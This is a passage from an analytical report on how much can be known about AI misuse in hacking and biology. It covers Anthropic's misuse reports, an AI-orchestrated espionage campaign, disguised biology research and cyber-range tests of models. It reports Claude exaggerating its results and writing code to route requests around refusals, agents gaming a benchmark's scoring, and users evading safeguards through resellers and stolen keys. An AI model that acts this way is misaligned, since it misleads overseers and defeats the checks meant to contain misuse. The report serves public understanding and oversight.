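Safeguards that stop a public chatbot from writing malware would probably have done little to stop an intruder from using a company's internal tool. A legislator who hears only that AI was involved in a $6.3 billion theft might therefore choose the wrong remedy.

Investigators can sometimes find better evidence. The Record covered another North Korean operation, which stole about $12 million from cryptocurrency users and also relied on fake job offers and infected coding tests. Investigators got into infrastructure that the hackers had set up and saw part of the operation from the inside. Hutchins, one of the researchers, said the hackers had used generative AI to refine their malware and to create fake companies and LinkedIn accounts. Investigators could hardly have learned this from the victims' computers alone. This much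 smaller theft produced firmer evidence of AI use than the largest one did, so the size of an incident is a poor guide to how much people can learn from it about AI.

Other cases never become public. Segal points out that an employee who suspects that a job interview infected his computer has a personal reason to say nothing, because reporting it would reveal that he was looking for another job. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but employees at any company targeted this way would have the same reason to stay quiet, so even an organisation with good logs may learn of a break-in late or only in part.

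### A bombing, and a chatbot discovered afterwards

On 1 January 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. The attack was immediately visible and could not be mistaken for a natural event, but police discovered AI's role only when they looked into his preparations. According to *Overlooking the obvious*, a Breaking Defense opinion article about AI and terrorism, law enforcement described it as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

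The wreckage of a bomb doesn't show whether its maker consulted a chatbot. Police could find out because they had identified a suspect and could examine what he had done beforehand. They learned that he had used AI, but not whether he needed it. According to the same article, earlier bombers in the United States got their instructions from weapons manuals and a terrorist magazine.

After a biological attack, too, investigators who identified the person responsible and recovered his conversations with a chatbot might learn more about AI's role than Binance has published about its own case. But they would have to suspect a crime before they looked for a culprit, so AI's role could stay hidden mainly because people mistook the attack for a natural outbreak.

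### How long people took to recognise biological releases

| Release | When it happened | When the cause became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, United States | Postmarked 18 September 2001 | First case confirmed 4 October 2001 | 16 days |
| Salmonella poisonings, Oregon | September and October 1984 | About September 1985 | About a year |
| Anthrax spraying, Tokyo | Summer 1993 | May 1996 | Nearly three years |
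| Anthrax leak, Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union | April 1979 | 1992 | About 13 years |

The anthrax letters should have been the easiest to recognise, because the two that investigators recovered from the September mailing, both addressed to news organisations in New York, told the reader to take penicillin. But doctors didn't confirm a case until 4 October, according to *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002). The patient worked for a media company in Florida, and *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) traced his exposure to contaminated mail at work.

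By then the letters had made nine people ill. Doctors diagnosed the other eight between 12 and 19 October, after they knew what to look for, and one had been ill for almost four weeks. People recognised the threat much faster once they were alert to it. When staff in Senator Tom Daschle's office opened another letter on 15 October, they quickly realised it might contain anthrax, and doctors promptly gave them preventive treatment. In all, 22 people fell ill and five died.

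In Oregon, followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh poisoned food in local restaurants to influence a county election. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* reports that 751 people fell ill and none died. The outbreak was obvious, and investigators traced most of the infections to 10 of the town's 36 restaurants. They also found bacteria with the same genetic profile and a trait shared by only about 2% of comparable strains. But the contaminated food differed from one restaurant to the next, so a single delivery could not easily explain the outbreak. The poisoning was confirmed as deliberate about a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused some of his own followers.

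In the summer of 1993, the cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of its headquarters in Tokyo's Kameido district. Residents lodged 118 complaints about the smell in a single day, according to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004). Environmental officials photographed the spraying and collected and refrigerated some of the fluid. They didn't test it for bacteria because they had no reason to suspect a biological weapon.

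The incident was largely forgotten until the cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and police began investigating its other activities. In May 1996, when prosecutors brought the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara, to court, the public learned what the mist had been. Scientists received the stored sample only in November 1999. It contained a strain that Japanese vets gave animals as a vaccine and that is generally harmless to healthy people. Takahashi and colleagues also surveyed doctors at 39 medical facilities near the building, and none remembered a case of anthrax or a serious unexplained illness of the kind it causes.

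Binance, too, missed the significance of an early sign when it dealt with the infected computer in June without realising that the hackers had used it to choose their next target. But within a week of the theft the company could publish a history going back almost five months, because its computers had recorded what happened. In Kameido the equivalent record was one test tube, which survived only because somebody had thought to keep it.

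The Sverdlovsk delay had a different cause. After anthrax escaped from a military facility, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth for years, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992. A decade later, Jernigan and colleagues still called it a "suspected accidental release". The case is mostly evidence of how well a closed state could suppress information, and weaker evidence of whether doctors can recognise an unusual outbreak.

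Outsiders can also discover a laboratory before it harms anyone, but this may take luck. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse wall and found an unlicensed laboratory inside. Nobody has shown that its operators were making weapons, but the case shows that inspectors can overlook a laboratory nobody has told them about.

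Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters, which were sent 21 years before ChatGPT's release. By her count, then, no AI-assisted biological attack has killed anyone. But a count of fatal attacks leaves out plots that police stopped and attempts that failed, where a chatbot's help would probably appear first.

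### Are biological attacks rare or just unseen?

Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, attributes the short list mostly to the drawbacks of biological weapons rather than to visibility. They are hard to make and work poorly as weapons. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and can't vaccinate his own side without giving the plan away. For almost any goal, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI also makes these alternatives easier to use, so Olvera doubts that it has yet changed which weapon an attacker would choose.

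Well-funded groups have struggled with biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo failed with anthrax several times. *Anthrax revisited* describes alleged efforts by al-Qaida to obtain and weaponise anthrax, which US officials said had failed despite rumours of help from Russian scientists. Aum's deadliest attack used a chemical weapon, as Olvera's argument would predict, but its choice of anthrax fits her argument less well. Members testified that they hoped an epidemic would start a world war and leave Asahara ruling the world, and a group with that goal won't be put off by a weapon that is hard to aim.

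But biological attacks can go unnoticed because they are difficult. The Kameido attack harmed nobody as far as anyone can tell, so no doctor saw a strange illness and no official went back to the refrigerator. If biological attacks are hard, most attempts will fail and may leave as little trace as this one, so the short list of known attacks doesn't show that few people try.

Even estimates of how many people *could* carry out an attack depend on visibility. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse the genetic code of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research organisation, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps up to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70 in total.

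Most of that gap comes from one assumption. Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and narrowed them to 4,000 to 7,000 by accounting for knowledge and equipment. He then assumed that only one in 100 of those could work unsupervised long enough to finish such a project unnoticed. Olvera reports that the two experts disagreed partly about whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night. If Montague is right, biological attacks are rare partly because preparations are visible to people nearby, even though the public and policymakers never see them. This protection would be weaker against someone with a private laboratory, as the Reedley case suggests.

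There is good reason to think some small attacks could go unseen. *Salmonella enterica Serotype Enteritidis Phage Type 4b Outbreak Associated with Bean Sprouts* describes a natural outbreak that health officials noticed because the bacterium was an unusual type. They would probably have missed an outbreak of a more common type. Most people with stomach illness never see a doctor, and not all who do have a laboratory test, so the investigators thought the true number of cases was probably several hundred. Someone who poisoned a few dozen people with a common bacterium might never be recorded as an attacker.

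If hidden attacks were common, trials, defectors and opened archives should keep revealing old ones. They have revealed a few. The Oregon and Kameido cases became clear only when members of the groups talked, and *Anthrax revisited* notes that Japanese investigators uncovered just a small part of Aum's programme. Still, police have broken up many extremist groups since then, so a large number of hidden attacks by groups seems unlikely, because it would require an unusual number of people to keep quiet.

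The test is much weaker for people who work alone, since they have no accomplices who could confess. A chatbot might also make the most difference for them, because they usually can't recruit a biologist, as a group can.

Biological attacks that kill many people, by contrast, really are rare. If there had been more of them, the large outbreaks would have attracted investigators, even if the cause took time to find. But if Olvera is right that these attacks have been rare partly because they are difficult to carry out, their rarity is reassuring only as long as they stay difficult.

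## What AI companies see on their own platforms

A company that runs a model on its own servers can often read what people ask the model to do, which victims and police usually can't. Anthropic and OpenAI have used this access to publish many cases of AI-assisted hacking, some of which outside researchers had already found. Anthropic published its first detailed cases from biology in September 2026. In one of them, a researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, and Anthropic still could not tell whether that person meant any harm. Part of the visibility gap between cyber and biology therefore remains even when a company can read the conversations.

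### From a flagged request to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the company's monitoring into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Detection often starts with a classifier, a program trained to recognise dangerous requests and flag or block them. Anthropic also gets leads from the staff who enforce its rules, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then examine an account's activity to work out what the user was doing and how.

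Next, the companies try to identify the user, which isn't always possible. They ban the accounts involved and use what they learned to improve the classifiers and other safeguards. When they think their findings are relevant, they share them with governments, security firms and the public.

The cases that AI companies publish are only part of the misuse on their platforms. A classifier flags only the kinds of requests it was designed to detect, investigators have time for only some of the flags, and the company chooses which investigations to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. Published cases can therefore show that a type of misuse happens, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

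### The November 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known report to come from this monitoring is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. Over the next ten days, its investigators traced the operation, banned accounts as they found them and alerted the authorities and some of the targets. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group.

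The hackers built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At its busiest, Claude carried out several operations a second, too many for a person to have directed each one.

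In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the hardest part of the system was building the framework, which people did. He thought the operation would have taken a team of about ten without AI. The hackers also had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated its successes and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work.

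Security researchers complained mostly about missing evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, so defenders had nothing to search for on their own systems. Investigators usually publish them, according to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a University of Melbourne article. SC Media listed other evidence that would have made the claims more convincing, including statements from the victims, confirmation by a government agency and analysis by an outside security firm. It added that the lack of this evidence didn't make the claims false.

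Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. The indicators would have helped those organisations defend themselves and let them check some of Anthropic's account. Legislators and journalists had to rely on what the company told them.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but raised the more basic problem that nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had sped up and which the hackers could have done as well with ordinary tools. This is the question of uplift, and indicators of compromise wouldn't have resolved it.

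The attribution to China also rests partly on evidence that the public hasn't seen, and Klein said he couldn't reveal everything. He mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, though working hours are weak evidence by themselves.

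Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they had private ones. She speculated that they wanted to be caught, as a message to Washington. Her puzzle is worth taking seriously even if that explanation is wrong, because Anthropic can catch only the hackers who use Claude, and the most careful groups may choose something else.

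The operation is easier to believe than the 80–90% figure. Anthropic had little reason to invent an attack in which its own product broke into government agencies, but it could benefit from making the product look very capable. News coverage also introduced errors, such as the opening of CyberScoop's article, which reported that Anthropic had claimed at least 30 organisations were breached, when roughly 30 were targeted.

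### A year of banned accounts

A single spectacular case doesn't show what ordinary misuse looks like. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample leaves out accounts banned in that period that lacked enough detail to classify.

They wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched the actions in it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 broad tactics, such as gaining entry, avoiding detection and stealing data. They found 13,873 actions across the 832 accounts, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

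Most users wanted help before an attack rather than during one. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, usually malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for *lateral movement*, moving from one computer to others inside a network the hacker has already entered. Those 54 had the highest average risk of any group, at 56.4 on the researchers' 100-point scale, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

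The score is the sum of ratings for the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added the ratings because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who built working malware but had no known victim. Adding them makes sense if the aim is to catch attackers early, but it also means that average scores can rise without more people being harmed.

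Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also saw users asking for more help with work inside networks. Requests shifted away from building tools and toward looking up the accounts on a compromised system.

If the real mix of attackers stayed the same all year, better detection could explain the whole rise only if riskier accounts became about two and a half times more likely to enter the dataset, relative to low-risk ones. That would be a big change in one year, so some of the rise is probably real. But a change that large is possible, because the dataset included only accounts with detailed records, and a small improvement in how Anthropic documented complex operations could have had a large effect.

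A rising share of riskier accounts also doesn't show that there are more attackers. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish how many accounts it banned in each half of the year and how much effort it put into finding them.

### When two sets of evidence meet

Outsiders can check company monitoring in cyber because other people often see the attack too. On 8 October 2025, the security firm Volexity reported with high confidence that a hacking group it called UTA0388 was using language models. Volexity had no access to the group's conversations with the models. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, it based its judgement on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions, and warned that no single piece of evidence could prove it.

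OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI phishing and scripting support* (2025) described banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of UTA0388 and of a group tracked by another firm, Proofpoint. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages (fake messages meant to trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware). OpenAI knew about the outside research, so its report and Volexity's aren't fully independent. Still, the shared email address links a ChatGPT account to an attack on real people, a link that neither Volexity nor OpenAI could have made alone.

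Other AI company reports also match outside research. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) linked Korean-language accounts to attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had described. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Russian-speaking spies had used Claude in attacks on more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. It said the spies had broken into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware to guests, a method Microsoft had described in a July report. This time Anthropic included indicators of compromise, so other defenders can test at least part of its account.

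The companies have described AI's contribution to attacks differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) said attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Google had similarly reported in January 2025 that state-backed hackers were using its Gemini models to save time on tasks such as research and fixing code. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers".

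Models became much better at hacking between those reports, which probably explains some of this difference. The claims are also more compatible than they sound. If a model lets one person do the work of ten, that person can run an operation that used to need a skilled team, even if every technique is old.

### Five cases from biology

The biology section of Anthropic's September 2026 report covers five sets of researchers:

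- **Chikungunya.** In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. It proposed *gain-of-function* research on the virus, which means altering an organism genetically to give it a new or stronger property. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.
- **Bird flu.** A researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan and analyse work on how a dangerous form of the virus adapts to mammals. The safeguards on Anthropic's better models confined this person to its weakest ones, and the company judged that the help was mainly clerical.
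- **Orthopoxviruses.** A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. It concerned the way this family of viruses, which includes smallpox, evades the immune system, and its stated focus was on weakening a virus.
- **Venoms.** A researcher with state support built a catalogue of venom components and a system for designing new ones. The aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but similar methods could produce paralysing agents.
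- **Toxins.** A researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep their descriptions vague in progress reports.

Anthropic withheld technical details and the names of the institutions and countries. It said the people involved were working scientists whom publicity could endanger, and that it was not accusing them of intending harm. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that in every case Anthropic suspected a link to a government or military in a country where it doesn't offer Claude, efforts to hide the user's location and identity, or both.

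Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, though the company didn't say how many.

News coverage made this sound worse. McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all 35 efforts as involving potentially concerning activity. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went further, saying that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons, which Anthropic never claimed.

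### Why reading the messages did not settle intent

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, doesn't think the cases are good evidence of a secret weapons programme. He said in an interview for *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) that the pathogens already threaten public health in parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious. Military involvement doesn't prove much either, because the US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, he would want to know what the researcher had published, what the institution was affiliated with, who funded the work, and whether the country had an active programme.

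Anthropic and Koblentz both see some significance in the efforts to get around the company's controls. Koblentz says secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but that scientists may just want the best tools for their careers. Another biosecurity expert told Gounder anonymously that the cases are consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European colleagues.

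In a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, everyone who uses it has to get around the block, including people working on cancer drugs, so evading the block does almost nothing to distinguish a weapons scientist from any other scientist there. The request for vague progress reports in the toxin case is better evidence, because most researchers don't need them. But someone protecting a commercial idea or a defensive project might also ask for them.

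Anthropic argues that users who openly state malicious intent are often amateurs, since a sophisticated user would disguise dangerous work as medical work. This is plausible, but if skilled weapons scientists and honest scientists have the same conversations with Claude, an innocent-looking conversation can't show whether a user is honest. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably distinguish the two groups, and that the company should offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has verified.

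The cases also come from a skewed sample. Anthropic says its users got around regional restrictions, and it banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for doing so. The 30-day search also covered state institutions. It would have been much less likely to find a person working alone in a permitted country, with a paid account in their own name. Yet much of the worry about AI and biology is about such people, who work without a state laboratory.

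### How outsiders reacted

Some biosecurity specialists were more alarmed by how the public learned of the five projects than by the projects themselves. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the attempts. But he called it bad news that these efforts were voluntary, and "more serious bad news" that no US policy required companies to evaluate their models for biological risks.

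In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel welcomed the report because he thought the debate had too often relied on competing assumptions. He wrote that people should neither dismiss the findings nor overreact to them, and that there was now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. The report's hacking cases support that claim, since criminals stole data and demanded money. The biology cases don't support such a firm conclusion, because Anthropic couldn't establish what the researchers intended.

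Others doubted that the report was evidence of anything. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quotes a user of X who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it uncritically. The complaint about verification is fair, because without a name, a country or an institution, no outsider can look up the grant application or ask the scientist about it.

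Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared evidence of this kind before. This seems right, at least for its main competitors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covered scams, online targeting and influence operations, and its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published a month after Anthropic's report, described two more influence operations. Google's January 2025 report dealt with hackers and propagandists. Neither company is known to have published comparable biological cases, though they may have seen some and kept them private, as Anthropic could have done.

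The biology cases appeared two and a half years after OpenAI began publishing reports about misuse. By then, Mythos had already made cyber a higher priority in the US. When their priorities changed, officials who relied on public company reports had therefore read about many cases of hacking but none involving biology.

### Two very different bodies of evidence

Anthropic assigns codes to the hacking groups in its report, such as GTG-1002 for the Chinese espionage group. Malpedia, a public malware library hosted by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists these codes so that researchers can connect reports about the same group. The five biology cases have no such codes.

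| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 832 banned accounts in one study, plus detailed case studies from several companies | Five case studies, plus about 35 research efforts in 30 days, most of them ordinary science |
| Shared classification | MITRE ATT&CK techniques and numbered groups | None used |
| Indicators of compromise | None made public in November 2025; published for several cases in September 2026 | None |
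| Clarity of intent | Usually clear, because users steal data, demand money or attack systems without permission | Undetermined in all five cases |
| Can outsiders check? | Partly, through victims, security firms and published indicators | Hardly at all without the withheld names |

The ratio of 832 cyber accounts to five biology cases doesn't measure how much more common AI misuse is in cyber. Guru and colleagues included every banned account with enough detail to classify, whereas Anthropic picked the biology cases as illustrations. The cyber accounts were also counted because investigators could tell that their owners were attacking someone. The five biology cases might not have counted if the same confidence about intent had been required.

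### What companies can't see

The largest blind spot is open-weight models, whose use developers can't monitor. Companies can also lose track of people who started on their platforms. Anthropic caught a consultant using Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service and banned the account. But the finished system ran on local models, so the ban didn't affect it.

Stolen and resold access makes it harder to tell who is using a model. Criminals steal the digital keys that businesses use to connect to Claude, so their requests appear to come from those businesses. In one operation they used a stolen key for about three weeks. The orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller that mixed the requests of more than a dozen unrelated customers, so the requests all appeared to come from one account.

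Resale can also accidentally reveal what users are doing. McPhillips reports that a user with suspected links to the Chinese military thought he was using Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. His requests went to Claude instead, so Anthropic saw surveillance work that he had not meant to show an American company.

Some customers buy a service with *zero data retention*, where the AI company does not keep their conversations. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. A filter may still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but investigators cannot read the conversation later. In the chikungunya case, dozens of life scientists were using a platform that normally sent their requests through such a service. Anthropic caught the grant application outside that service.

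The same case shows that a ban can achieve little. Anthropic removed the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The platform then began sending sensitive biology questions to other companies' models that were less likely to refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this rerouting, because the developer had presented it as a fix for a model that refused too many harmless questions.

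When people spread their work over several models, each company sees only part of it. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that this practice was becoming more common. In hacking, investigators may later be able to piece the parts together from a victim's logs. The chikungunya researchers had no victim, so if Anthropic had missed the application, the other AI companies would have had the next chance to notice. They would have needed to recognise an unremarkable question about a virus as part of something larger.

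### What companies gain from publishing

A report about misuse is also publicity. A story about spies choosing Claude, for example, suggests that the model is very good at hacking. The security researcher Daniel Card called the November 2025 disclosure a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. According to The Stack, Anthropic's security chief boasted in 2024 about an earlier model's ability to find software flaws, but an outside researcher then pointed out that the model appeared to have invented the flaw in the security chief's example.

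Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the more serious accusation that Anthropic was frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has proposed regulation under which developers of the most capable models would be required to test them for dangers including biological and cyber ones, and to answer to a government agency. These rules would apply to Anthropic too, but a company that already does much of this testing would find them easier to follow than a rival that doesn't. LeCun also had an interest in the outcome, because Meta was giving away open-weight models at the time.

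These motives are a reason to be careful with claims that make the company look good, such as the 80–90% figure. Embarrassing claims are easier to accept, because a company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards could have left them out. Anthropic admitted that Claude helped build a way around its own refusals, that the chikungunya platform's operator returned within days of a ban, and that Claude gave in after first refusing in one surveillance case.

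Anthropic could also let outsiders check the biology cases without publicly naming the scientists, by showing the full records to a few independent biologists and weapons experts under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI did something similar when it let METR's investigators read its agents' messages after the Hugging Face break-in. The experts could use the scientists' names to look up the publications, funding and affiliations that Koblentz says he would need. Anthropic says it gave its findings on the chikungunya platform to government authorities and the affected AI companies, so some officials may already know far more than its readers do.

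## Tests of AI hacking ability: capture-the-flag exercises, simulated networks and real software

Outsiders can't read the conversations behind Anthropic's misuse reports, but they can test what AI models can do, and for hacking these tests give unusually clear results. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took over a small, weakly defended simulated network in three of ten attempts. By December, two newer models had broken through a much better protected network in every run they completed. No one was actively defending the networks, so these results are better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how much harm they could do.

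### Why hacking is easy to test

A computer can check whether a hack has worked. In a *capture-the-flag* test, the testers hide a string of characters that the model can reach only by breaking in. The model passes if it returns the right string, so no expert has to judge whether its answer looked dangerous. CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 old flaws in real programs, also uses an automatic check. The model has to make a program crash, and it gets credit only if the same attack fails on a repaired version, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

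Trials are also cheap. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) describes a difficult exercise that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in just over ten minutes for $1.73. Testers can therefore repeat an exercise many times to measure how reliable a model is. They can do this lawfully on their own computers by installing a copy of a program or building an imitation company network.

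Automatic scoring can be gamed. OpenAI's agents, for example, worked out how to produce ExploitGym's hidden strings without doing the hacking. A perfect score may also be impossible. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch that only 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws allow the kind of attack the test requires, so a score of 65% could be close to the maximum.

### Capture-the-flag tests and how models outgrew them

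The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested leading models with capture-the-flag exercises since 2023. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which the institute published in April 2026, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner exercises. No model completed an expert exercise before April 2025.

The Decoder reports that every leading model has been able to solve all the basic exercises since at least February 2026. On the expert exercises, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 48.6% of the time, GPT-5.4 52.4%, Mythos 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%. The difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 is within the margin of error. The institute's April article gave Mythos 73%, which is another reason not to give much weight to a gap of a few points.

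Scores also depend on how many attempts the testers allow. The institute reports the average success rate of single attempts, while OpenAI has given credit on its own exercises if any of 12 attempts works. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would score 20% by the first method and about 93% by the second. The second method better measures the threat from an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, while the first is better if one failed attempt would expose the attacker.

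The institute also estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026.

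By then the exercises were too easy. Mythos completed all six of the longest ones on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. The institute estimated that each would take an expert at least eight hours. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate a time horizon. Epoch found that Mythos had also come close to the maximum on CyberGym and on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level exercises, so even a much better model could score only slightly higher on them.

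Even a perfect score on capture-the-flag exercises wouldn't show that a model can carry out a whole attack, because each exercise tests a separate skill. In his talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), Mahmoud Ghanem also criticised the exercises as too simple and unrealistic, and said they poorly represent the monitoring that real defenders do. The institute was already building larger simulations to address these problems.

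### Simulated networks

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. The institute's first well-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 computers. To complete it, a model must steal data from a protected database through a chain of 32 steps. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so testers can measure partial progress. In April, Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16.

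A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos at first got stuck in the office part of the network and failed the range, which revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos completed the range a few weeks later.

| Range | Results published | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
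| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. If both versions of Mythos had the same true success rate on The Last Ones, a gap at least as large as three successes versus six would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because twelve successes in twelve attempts rule out a true success rate below about 78% at the 95% confidence level.

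Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike the institute's earlier ranges, this one has no weak route deliberately left for models to find. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

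The work took five months, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in a median of 15.4 hours, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models were given only the goal and had to work out how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools, which the institute hadn't seen models do in its earlier ranges.

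But the testers had switched off the safeguards that make these models refuse to help with hacking, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The network was also smaller than most real ones and had no cloud services or real users. A smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through, so its size may or may not have made the test easier.

The institute also set up the range incorrectly. The models started without passwords, but they could reach internal systems that should have been closed to them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that this in effect gave them the position of an intruder who already had a foothold. The mistake can't account for the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range. But because of it, the test didn't establish whether either Astra model could have broken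 in from outside.

The ability to take over a hardened network from a foothold is still worrying. Binance's hackers gained their foothold by deceiving employees, and Anthropic rated the few banned Claude users who moved around inside networks as the riskiest on average.

### Flaws in real software

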